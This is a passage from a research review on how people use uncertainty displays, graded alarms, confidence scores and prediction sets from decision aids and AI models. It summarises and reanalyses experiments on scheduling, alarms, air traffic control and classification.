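Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, studied 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom were ward managers or assistant managers. The staff saw forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many colleagues would be absent. Each person used three versions of the display: one without uncertainty, one with a shaded 95% interval, and one with both the interval and a record of how past forecasts had turned out.

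The participants named the days that fitted various descriptions, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 to 1, where 1 meant naming all the right days and no others. They averaged at least 0.94 for naming the days on which staffing needed to change. With the interval display, they averaged only 0.38 for naming the days when the care forecast was least uncertain and 0.31 for those when the absence forecast was most uncertain. Many looked for where the shaded band was highest or lowest instead of where it was widest or narrowest. An optional on-screen note explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty, but some people who had read it still made this mistake.

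Adding the interval lowered people's average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. When the display also included the record of past forecasts, average confidence was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the other versions. Performance on the questions common to all three displays did not change significantly, and confidence was not significantly related to performance.

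Lower confidence is not necessarily bad, because a forecast without an interval can look more certain than it is. But staff who cannot tell which days are uncertain may become less sure about all of them. The study does not show whether uncertainty information would lead to better schedules. Its performance questions tested whether people could read the forecasts, and the screen already highlighted the days that needed action. With 16 participants, it could also have missed a modest effect.

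### Numeracy and expertise

Whether people benefit from percentages and intervals may depend on their numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Fröhlich and colleagues cite research in which even well-educated adults had trouble with simple probability questions. Rollwagen and colleagues describe a skin-cancer screening experiment by Cao, Liu and Huang in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI model. The quality of people's joint decisions with the model varied with their age and familiarity with statistics.

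But people with limited numeracy may still be able to use uncertainty information. *Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that interval forecasts helped a wide range of users, not only students, and that the benefits did not depend on education. People may not need to calculate much if the display shows the probability that matters for their decision.

People who are experienced in a job may still have trouble reading charts. The ward managers rated themselves as highly experienced in scheduling, but many participants misread the intervals. In an experiment with ice-thickness forecasts, however, experts made more economically rational decisions than non-experts and inferred more uncertainty from the forecasts. Experts may also have less use for an indicator because they already have their own sense of when a forecast is doubtful. One experienced planner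 in the hospital study saw little value in being told that the program was uncertain, while another participant thought the display would help people new to the job.

### From understanding to action

People can understand an indicator and still not know how to act on it. One hospital participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another said that high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to plan for extra staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend including such suggestions in the display, but they did not test this.

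The ice-thickness experiment also suggests that changing how people understand uncertainty may not change their decisions. Participants inferred different amounts of uncertainty from worded probabilities and several kinds of graph, but their decisions did not differ consistently between formats.

People can understand what a 20% chance of freezing means and still leave the roads unsalted because 20% sounds low. In the road experiment, the students knew they could salt the roads, but many acted at the wrong threshold. Salting became worthwhile at a 17% chance of freezing. Of the 155 students who saw the chance of freezing, 34 said they had used a cut-off for it, which averaged about 31% among those who saw percentages and 27 days out of 100 among those who saw frequencies. Only 2 of the 155 described weighing the cost of salting against the penalty.

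In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc tried two ways of explaining the right threshold. Some students got the calculation behind the advice, and others were told why following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation significantly improved overall decision quality or trust. The advice may have been hard to accept because salting was worthwhile even when a freeze was unlikely. In the half of the game with better forecasts, the advice was to salt on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those.

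A third experiment, with 178 students, combined the advice with the chance of freezing. The expected cost per night was $1,034 for students who saw percentages and $1,054 for those who saw frequencies, compared with $1,121 for those who saw only the temperature. LeClerc concludes that the combination works best, but no group in this experiment saw the numbers without the advice, so the lower costs may have come from the numbers alone. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students with both percentages and advice failed to salt 60% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the temperature.

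## When false alarms are common, do graded alarms keep people responding well?

Graded alarms help people respond to the alerts most likely to be true and ignore those most likely to be false. In most laboratory comparisons, they lead to fewer errors than a binary alarm that goes off on weak evidence. But raising the binary alarm's threshold can work at least as well, and people seldom ignore alerts of any kind when they have the means and time to check them.

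### Why most alarms are false

Designers usually set an alarm's threshold low because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. A low threshold catches nearly every real event, but many harmless readings also trigger the alarm. When real events are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of a flag on an aid that seldom errs.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated alarm that caught 80% of faulty products and also went off for 40% of sound ones. If 80 products in 100 are faulty, the alarm gives 64 true alerts and 8 false ones, so 89% of its alerts are correct (its positive predictive value). If only 5 in 100 are faulty, it gives 4 true alerts and 38 false ones, so fewer than 10% are correct.

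Some systems in use have alarms this poor. Conflict alerts warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, of which expert reviewers classed 313 as false. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route control centres were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it cannot show whether controllers ignored alerts they should have answered.

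### Answering, ignoring and matching

In the first of four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They had two equally important jobs, ordering chemicals (a subtraction task) and repairing containers with a faulty product. A red or green light showed how the alarm system had classified each container, and the students had five seconds to request a repair or let the container pass. They had no other information about the container. A correct repair decision earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and each correct chemical order earned 1.5.

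The students practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then the researchers told them how often the lights had been right. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. By the second round of 100 containers, the 10% group responded to about 16% of its alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups responded to nearly all of theirs.

At the lower levels, the averages looked like probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true. But individual students differed widely. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and 3 answered nearly all.

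Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30 of 100 alarms are true. Someone who ignores them all makes 30 errors. Someone who answers 30 at random will, on average, answer 21 false alarms and miss 21 true ones, for a total of 42 errors. Because both kinds of error counted equally, the students who ignored nearly every alarm chose well, and they also had more time for ordering chemicals. The same habit would be dangerous in a plant where a missed fault could cause an explosion.

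Earlier experiments had found both slow responses and matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as are true. Manzey and colleagues report that Getty and colleagues found people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most participants matched, and only about a tenth responded to every alarm or to none.

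People may ignore alarms without distrusting them. *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2010) appears to report on the same group of 56 students. Their response rates correlated more strongly with how reliable they thought the alarms were (0.65) than with how much they said they trusted them (0.35). Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true, which made them hardest to predict. It was higher when only 10% were true, although the students ignored most of those alarms.

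### When people can check an alarm

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check the container by opening an image that always showed whether it was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals.

Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues checked almost all alarms even when 90% were false, and no one in the groups with mostly false alarms ignored more than 90% of them. The researchers had expected students to check most when half the alarms were true and to ignore alarms that were nearly always false. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms in the group where 10% were true, but on only 82% in the group where 70% were true, where more students answered without checking.

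The checks took time from the other job. In the three groups whose alarms were true half the time or less, students placed about 61 correct orders per round, compared with 75 in the first experiment. For the 10% group, checking may have lost more points than it gained. Each round had about 42 alarms, 4 of them true. Checking every alarm instead of ignoring them all would turn 4 errors into correct decisions and gain 16 points, but 14 lost orders are worth 21 points.

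In the third experiment, each check took the 60 students about 14 seconds. They checked somewhat less often, but only three ignored more than 80% of their alarms. In the fourth, another 60 students did the shorter check and had a third job, exchanging coolant between tanks.

| Experiment | Students | Way to check | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignored them |
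| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | Checked them |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | Checked them |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds, with a third job | Ignored them |

The extra job brought the cry-wolf effect back, but only for students whose alarms were true 10% of the time. Students in the 30% and 50% groups still checked most of their alarms.

Students tolerated misses much less than false alarms. They often answered without checking when 90% of alarms were true, but seldom ignored alarms without checking when 90% were false, although the risk of error was the same in both cases. They also checked green lights readily. In the second experiment, they checked almost none when 98% of green lights were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. In the fourth experiment, which included the extra job, they checked only about 9% when 93% were correct.

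These checks were unusually good because they always gave the right answer. The experiments therefore show that people are willing to check when checking works, but they give less reason to expect that people will keep checking when the result is often inconclusive.

### False alerts in air traffic control

Controllers can also check an alert by looking at the aircraft on radar. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in records of 495 real conflict alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates from 28% to 58%.

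Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers there failed to respond to true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert went off. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper from the same project, covered five facilities and found that those with more false alerts did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

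The alerts in this study were true much more often than those in the worst laboratory groups. Even where 58% were false, 42% were true, which is above the level at which Getty and colleagues saw slow responses. The five facilities may also have differed in traffic, staffing or training, which could hide an effect. The results show that experienced people with a good view of the situation can cope with many false alerts, but they don't show that such people could cope with the West African system, where fewer than 1% of alerts were true.

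However, Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft were harder to picture, controllers depended more on the system while it was silent but complied less with its alerts. Controllers may most need help in these cases.

### Dividing alerts by how likely they are to be true

A likelihood alarm indicates how likely a signal is, which gives people more information without requiring them to check. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a colour version and a synthetic speech version with only four participants, who did a tracking task while also watching four numbers for a signal. The researchers concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention and make decisions without necessarily adding to their mental load.

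A likelihood alarm may also protect the system's reputation. When a product turns out to be sound, a yellow light meaning "possibly faulty" has not been proved wrong, whereas a red light meaning "faulty" has, so people may be more forgiving of false yellow alerts.

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm designs with 44 master's students in the simulated plant. The binary alarm had green and red lights, the three-stage alarm added yellow, and the four-stage alarm added yellow and amber. Students had five seconds to decide on each container and no way to check. They practised with feedback, and the researchers then told them how often each kind of alert was true. Students lost 2 points for every wrong decision and earned 1.5 for every correct order of chemicals.

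All three designs had the same sensitivity (d′ = 1.7), meaning that the average readings for faulty and sound containers were 1.7 standard deviations apart. Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty. Each design gave 68 alerts and showed green for the other 32, so the designs differed only in how they divided up the 68 alerts. The numbers of true and false alerts below are calculated from the reported predictive values and rounded to whole containers.

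| Design | Alert | Number | True | False | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 29 | 39 | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 37 | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 28 | 1 |

Students with the binary alarm answered just over half of their alerts. Those with the three-stage alarm answered every red alert but fewer than a quarter of the yellow ones. They answered 28 alerts in total, 10 fewer than the binary group, though total responses did not differ significantly between designs. The cry-wolf effect persisted with the three-stage alarm but shifted to the yellow alerts, which were usually false.

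Students made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the binary one, and all the differences were significant. Both likelihood alarms led to fewer needless repairs than the binary alarm. The alarms did not differ significantly in how many faulty containers students missed or how well students ordered chemicals. These results would be a weak argument for replacing a binary alarm in a plant where misses are the main danger.

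### The fewest errors each design allows

The predictive values show how well a perfect decision-maker could have done. When ignoring a true alert is as bad as responding to a false one, people should respond to an alert only if it is more likely to be true than false.

With the binary alarm, only 29 of the 68 alerts are true, so the best policy is to ignore them all. That misses those 29 faulty containers and one more for which the light stayed green, for a total of 30 errors. With the three-stage alarm, the best policy is to respond to red alerts and ignore yellow ones. That leads to 2 needless repairs, 15 faulty containers missed on yellow and 1 missed on green, for a total of 18 errors.

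With four stages, the total is also 18 errors. Answering red leads to 2 needless repairs, ignoring yellow misses 6 faulty containers, and ignoring green misses 1 more. Amber alerts are true half the time, so they lead to 9 errors whether people answer or ignore them. The fourth stage therefore doesn't help an ideal user here.

The response counts also let us estimate how many errors the students made. The students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour, so chance should have determined which alerts they answered correctly.

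| Design | Fewest possible errors | Estimated errors | Needless repairs | Faulty containers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 30 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Three-stage | 18 | 23 | 11 | 13 |
| Four-stage | 18 | 19 | 9 | 10 |

(The last two columns may not add up to the estimated total because of rounding.)

Students made about 17 fewer errors with the four-stage alarm than with the binary alarm. Twelve of the 17 are due to better information, which lowered the fewest possible errors from 30 to 18. The other five are due to students using the information better. With the binary alarm, they made about six more errors than if they had ignored every alert, but with the four-stage alarm they came within one error of the minimum.

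Students did better with four stages than with three entirely because they used the alerts more effectively. With three stages, they answered 12 yellow alerts, which added about five errors because most of those alerts were false. With four stages, yellow alerts were false so often that students rarely answered them.

The estimates also suggest about four fewer misses with the four-stage alarm than with the binary one, a difference that a study with groups of about 15 people could easily fail to detect.

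### A fourth stage or a higher threshold?

Wiczorek and colleagues doubted whether the extra stage itself had helped. Students had treated yellow much like green and responded to most amber alerts, so they may have been using the four-stage alarm as a binary alarm with a higher threshold. If so, a binary alarm that went off only for amber and red cases should work just as well.

The counts support this idea. Such an alarm would give 34 alerts, 23 true and 11 false. Someone who answered them all would make 11 needless repairs and miss the 7 faulty containers for which the alarm stayed green, for a total of 18 errors. That is close to the minimum for a single threshold, which is about 17 errors with the same sensitivity and 30 faulty containers in 100.

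In *The more the better?*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) tested alarms with three, four and five stages on 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but five stages were no better than four. This result fits either explanation, because no group had a binary alarm with a higher threshold.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do We Really Need More Stages?*, added that group, which used a binary alarm with the higher threshold. This threshold made 69% of its alerts true. They kept the same sensitivity, share of faulty containers and three original designs. They recruited 60 students and analysed data from 59.

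People who used the higher-threshold binary alarm separated faulty containers from sound ones significantly better than any other group. They all got the same score because they all answered every alert and left every green light alone. The four-stage alarm was significantly better than the low-threshold binary alarm on this measure, but the three-stage alarm was not.

The group with the higher-threshold alarm also missed the fewest faulty containers, even though their alarm missed the most. In the worked example, the low-threshold alarm misses 1 fault, and people miss about 13 more because they answer only some of its alerts. Raising the threshold increases the alarm's misses to 7. People can therefore catch more faults with an alarm they always answer than with a more sensitive one they often ignore.

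Many of the students with the four-stage alarm had simplified their task in the way the earlier study suggested. Ten of 14 ignored most yellow alerts, and at least half responded to nearly all amber ones. Zirk and colleagues still see the four-stage alarm as a good compromise, because designers could be held responsible for misses and so may be unwilling to install an alarm that often stays silent when something is wrong.

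The best threshold also depends on the costs of errors. The next table uses the counts from the worked example to give the lowest possible total cost when a needless repair costs 1 and a miss costs 1, 2 or 8.

| Design | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 2 | Miss costs 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low threshold | 30 | 41 | 47 |
| Binary, higher threshold | 18 | 25 | 67 |
| Three-stage | 18 | 34 | 47 |
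| Four-stage | 18 | 25 | 47 |

At each cost, one of the binary alarms does as well as the four-stage alarm. More generally, if people can only act or not act, have no other evidence and always face the same costs, a single well-placed threshold is as good as any number of stages. The advantage of the four-stage alarm is that it works well at all three costs, so it suits a system whose users face different costs or whose designer does not know the costs.

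When a miss costs eight times as much as a needless repair, people should answer every alert, including the yellow ones that are true only 18% of the time. The students' behaviour suggests that many people would not do so unprompted. Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm when misses are very costly and operators cannot check whether an alarm is true. Airline pilots are already required to respond to every collision-avoidance alert.

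None of these experiments reproduced very rare events. If only 1 container in 100 were faulty, the likelihood alarms' red alerts would be true about 14% of the time instead of 88%, and their amber alerts about 2% of the time. To fix this, a designer would need to set a much higher threshold for the top stage or use a more sensitive detector. Adding more amber stages would not be enough. Red and amber flags on a decision aid that is rarely wrong would have the same problem if the designer had set the colours using a test set full of the aid's errors.

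### Likelihood alarms when people can check

Graded alarms can be more useful when people can check an alert as well as answer or ignore it. They can answer red alerts at once, check amber ones and get on with other work when the light is green.

For *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey tested this with 60 people in the simulated plant. Half had a binary alarm and half had a three-stage alarm. Half of each group could check containers.

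| | Binary, red | Three-stage, red | Three-stage, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, no check available | 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Answered at once, check available | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked, check available | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People made fewer wrong decisions with the three-stage alarm when they could not check, but similarly few with either alarm when they could. With the three-stage alarm, they also ordered more chemicals correctly, whether or not they could check. Combining the three-stage alarm with a check therefore worked best overall, with few wrong decisions and less harm to the other job.

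The time saved by checking less can explain only part of this. Both alarms gave 68 alerts, so the checking rates imply about 63 checks with the binary alarm and 54 with the three-stage one. Wiczorek and Manzey also concluded that being able to check alerts reduced ordering only for people with the binary alarm. But their test of whether this reduction differed between the alarms was far from significant, so the experiment does not establish that the three-stage alarm prevented it.

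*Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two later studies in which graded alarms had no benefit over binary alarms when checking was more demanding. Changing the proportions of the different alerts made no difference. The advantage of graded alarms may therefore depend on checks that are quick and conclusive.

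In two cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, each with 12 student pilots, the pilots could see the traffic themselves while they kept a cursor on target as a stand-in for flying. Adding an amber "maybe" alert to the red one did not generally help in either experiment. In the first, pilots tracked the target less accurately with the extra alert. In the second, they detected conflicts less accurately with it when tracking was difficult. The amber alert marked aircraft that would pass almost exactly at the limit for a conflict, so it drew attention to the cases that were hardest to judge by eye.

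False alarms did little harm in these experiments. When the system in the second experiment gave four false alarms for every miss, rather than one, pilots responded about a second more slowly in some conditions, but they detected conflicts much more accurately and tracked the target better. About 70% of the alerts in that experiment were true, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems whose alerts are mostly false.

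Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, found a larger drawback in an experiment with baggage scans. Graduate students searched for knives, guns and other forbidden items with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each person saw 100 images with binary advice ("danger" or "safe") and 100 with graded advice, which added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. They could always inspect the image themselves.

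Graded and binary advice did not differ significantly when the aid was right 70% or 80% of the time. At 90%, people did worse with graded advice. Their average sensitivity was 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone. People with binary advice did about 11% better than the aid alone. Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused people without adding much useful information, and recommends graded advice only for less reliable aids.

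Confusion about the uncertain images alone could hardly have caused such a large drop. At 90% reliability, only 16 images in 100 were labelled "warning" or "possible safe". Someone who guessed on those and followed the aid on the rest would still have had a sensitivity above 2.2. If the drop was real, people probably also overruled some of the aid's confident advice, which would be spill-over.

But there were only six people at each level of reliability, so one or two of them could have produced the result. Zhou recruited 21 people, analysed data from 18 and explains only one of the three exclusions, that of a person who was less accurate than the aid. Leaving out such people makes the combination of person and aid look better than it is. The recommendation to use graded advice with less reliable aids rests mainly on participants' stated preferences, since their accuracy with those aids did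 not differ significantly.

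## Does showing an aid's confidence score improve decisions?

Showing a confidence score usually changes how often people follow an aid, but it only sometimes improves their decisions. When experiments find a gain over showing the aid's answer alone, it tends to be small. The clearest benefit comes from a cockpit study in which low-confidence advice was usually wrong, so pilots could do better by rejecting it.

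### Pilots and a changing confidence display

In that study, McGuirl and Sarter compared two groups of 15 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and respond to icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, which Price (2012) gives as 70% in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other group saw the aid's confidence in its current advice and its confidence on the previous four approaches.

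Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change stalled significantly less often, and Price reports that the other group made twice as many errors on the main task. Pilots with the display were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A pilot who follows wrong advice may still avoid a stall by reversing in time.

The confidence display was unusually informative. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that the aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high but only 25% of the time when it was low. If each case had just two possible responses, a pilot who always did the opposite of low-confidence advice would be right 75% of the time without knowing anything about the ice. Some pilots reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, including the quarter that was right.

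Few designers would leave an aid whose low-confidence answers are wrong more often than right, because they could make it more accurate by reversing those answers. Reversing an answer was less simple in the real task, since several combinations of controls could keep the aircraft safe. The experiment shows that pilots can use a strong confidence signal, but it gives less reason to expect a benefit when low-confidence advice is still more likely to be right than wrong.

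The experiment also leaves unclear whether the confidence display demanded extra attention. Pilots had to watch for an equipment failure that happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display did not demand extra attention. Price objects that a test everyone fails cannot show whether one display was more demanding than the other. The display also combined current confidence with recent history, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

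### When low-confidence advice is still probably right

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment with a weaker signal. On each of 200 missions, 131 students chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. An aid recommended one of them and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, the screen also showed whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students knew that the aid was right 90% of the time when "highly" confident and 60% of the time when "somewhat" confident. Each label appeared on about half the missions, which gives an AUROC of about 0.70.

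The labels had no significant overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload, trust or perceived usability. But when the aid was only "somewhat" confident, the students rejected its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, took longer and reported a higher workload. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not differ significantly between the two labels.

More caution did not help because the advice was right in 60 of every 100 missions marked "somewhat confident" and wrong in only 40. A student who rejects an extra 10% of both kinds gains 4 right decisions and loses 6. Extra rejections increase the number of right decisions only if they fall on wrong advice at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they fall on right advice. Doing the opposite of the advice, as some of the pilots did, would make the student right only 40% of the time.

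Even an ideal user would have gained little from the labels. A student with no view of their own would do best to follow the aid on every mission, and would be right 75% of the time with or without the labels. If a student could tell good advice from bad with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, the standard formulas of signal detection theory imply that ideal decisions would be right on about 77.7% of missions without the labels and 80.3% with them. With a sensitivity of 2, the gain would be about 1.5 percentage points.

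A low score could help more if it led people to examine the doubtful cases and find the errors. The students took longer to decide on low-confidence missions, but they were not significantly better at telling right advice from wrong on them. These missions were no harder to check than the others, because the researchers assigned the labels at random among the right recommendations and among the wrong ones. Real aids, by contrast, are often least confident on cases that people also find hard, as may have happened in the income experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy.

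Showing the aid's working helped more. In half the missions, the display also showed which factors the aid had considered and how it had scored each vehicle. This made students faster and more accurate, mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. It did not make them reject significantly more wrong advice, and it did not make the confidence labels more useful.

Confidence scores may help more when people are short of time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that people in the successful experiments with graded alarms had a second task, whereas these students had only one. A busy person can save effort by accepting high-confidence advice at once, even if the score does not make any single decision more accurate.

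Other experiments with simple tasks also found no benefit. In two studies by Bartlett and McCarley, people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. The aid showed its certainty as a numerical rating, a percentage or a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, and none of these formats improved how people used it.

Price tested confidence displays in an aid for choosing a prescription drug plan. Some people saw the aid's confidence in one of several forms, including facial expressions, and a control group didn't see it at all. Neither trust nor performance differed between the control group and the others. Price concluded that designers should compare a confidence display with no display before investing in one, because accurate scores are hard to produce.

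### Gains over the aid's answer alone

*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment with 445 people in which showing a machine-learning model's uncertainty had a small benefit. Each participant classified individuals from one of three data sets, covering income, credit risk or school performance. Some worked alone, some saw a model's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

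The researchers measured the model's uncertainty about a case by making 100 slightly altered copies of it and recording the probabilities the model gave the copies. They used the true answers to check that these probabilities were a good guide to the model's errors. A working aid would not have the true answer for a new case, so its scores might be less informative.

People who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). Judging by the test statistics, this gain was about a quarter as large as the gain from showing the prediction alone. Participants who saw the uncertainty also had confidence that matched their accuracy more closely, and they took no longer to decide.

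Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty were more accurate than the predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only predictions. Most of the gain therefore came from people getting closer to the model's accuracy. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people rarely beat the model because both had the same information about each case.

A second experiment, with 600 people, compared four uncertainty displays, which showed either a single probability or a distribution of probabilities, using either a needle or dots. Accuracy did not differ significantly between them. With only two possible answers, one probability may be all a person needs, unlike in the bus experiment. All four groups saw uncertainty information, so this experiment did not retest whether showing it is better than showing none.

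*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared confidence scores with another way of describing a model's weaknesses. In the study, 272 people judged whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was right on 32 of the 40 cases. One group saw the model's confidence in each prediction. Another group saw how accurate the model had been for similar individuals, as grouped by a second model trained to sort cases by how likely the first was to be wrong.

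| What participants saw | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No aid | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the model's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people with no aid, and their averages were also higher than the model's own accuracy of 80%. Adding confidence to the prediction raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, but the published analysis compares each group only with the unaided group. Judging by the reported spread of scores, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is promising but not firm evidence that showing confidence helps.

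Behzad and colleagues assigned people to the four aided groups at random but collected the unaided group's data separately. Differences among the aided groups are therefore better evidence about the scores than differences from the unaided group.

The researchers had hoped that describing the model's strengths and weaknesses would help people more than showing its confidence. The group given the description had a slightly lower average result, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the model's errors. Both groups also saw similar information, since "accuracy for similar people" is, like confidence, a percentage attached to each prediction.

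Showing a score for each answer, rather than only the top one, can also help people see which alternatives are plausible. In *Combining Uncertainty Information With AI Recommendations Supports Calibration With Domain Knowledge*, Subramanian et al. (2023) had people identify plants and animals with an image-recognition model. People were significantly more accurate, but no more confident, when the display included the probability that each label was correct. Someone who knows the top label is wrong can use these probabilities to choose among the others.

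### Scores that point the wrong way

Even an informative confidence score is sometimes high when the answer is wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose their cases so that the model's confidence was below 80% on half its errors and above 80% on the other half. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, people who also saw the confidence scores were less likely to accept the low-confidence errors but more likely to accept the high-confidence ones.

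In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right only about 26% of the time.

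On eight of the 20 puzzles, the label showed high confidence for right advice or low confidence for wrong advice. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On another seven, the label showed high confidence for wrong advice or low confidence for right advice, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The other five had medium confidence.

The next table converts the study's odds for two kinds of mistake into percentages. The middle column covers people who first answered wrongly and then saw correct advice, and the last column covers those who first answered correctly and then saw wrong advice.

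| Stated confidence | Still wrong after right advice | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High | 35% | 32% |
| Medium | 59% | 7% |
| Low | 86% | 12% |

Low confidence scores kept some people from following wrong advice but also led many to reject correct advice that they needed. The second effect was larger, and it probably applied to more decisions because the puzzles were so hard that most people would have started with a wrong answer. An aid that understates its confidence can therefore make decisions worse when it is more accurate than its users.

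Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label "calibrated" if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and "miscalibrated" otherwise. But calibration usually describes a set of outputs, not a single one. Even a perfectly calibrated aid can give right answers a low score. Such cases would become rarer only with better discrimination, meaning scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

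The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it cannot show whether the labels helped overall. Everyone saw the same advice and label for a given puzzle, so some of the 18-point difference may be due to which puzzles got which labels. But the large effect of stated confidence on whether people accepted the advice is consistent with the other experiments.

People's ratings of the advice were a poor guide to its quality. On a four-point scale, they rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. Ratings differed much less between advice with a correct confidence label (2.21) and advice with a misleading one (2.09). A designer who relied on user ratings might build an aid that shows high confidence too often.

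Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people could make better decisions when an AI showed deliberately exaggerated confidence scores (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, cited by Fregosi and colleagues). If people treat a 90% score as though it meant 75%, showing a higher score may bring their response closer to what the true probability justifies. But exaggeration also makes wrong answers more persuasive and would mislead anyone who took the score at face value.

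### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a short list of answers that contains the correct one at a rate the designer chooses, such as 90%. A longer list means the model is less certain. For example, the list might be only "fox" for a clear photograph, but "fox, coyote, wolf" for a blurred one.

The usual method, conformal prediction, uses cases with known answers to set a cut-off. Suppose a designer has 99 photographs with known labels. For each one, the designer notes the probability that the model gave to the true label, then ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th as the cut-off. For a new photograph, the set includes every label whose probability is at least that high.

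This works because a new photograph of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so its true label has a 90% chance of ranking high enough to be in the set. The model's probabilities do not have to be calibrated, but poor probabilities make the sets longer.

However, the 90% is an average over all cases. If 80% of photographs are easy and their sets contain the true label 98% of the time, the sets for the hard photographs need to contain it only 58% of the time for the average to reach 90%. The guarantee can fail if new photographs differ from those the designer used to set the cut-off.

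For someone who always chooses from the set, accuracy is the product of two rates:

Accuracy = share of sets that contain the true answer × share of those from which the person picks it

Suppose a person alone is right 75% of the time, and an aid shows them sets of possible answers, 95% of which contain the true one. If the person picks the true answer from 85% of the sets that contain it, accuracy rises to about 81%, but if they pick it from only 75%, accuracy falls to about 71%. Longer sets contain the true answer more often but leave the person more answers to choose from.

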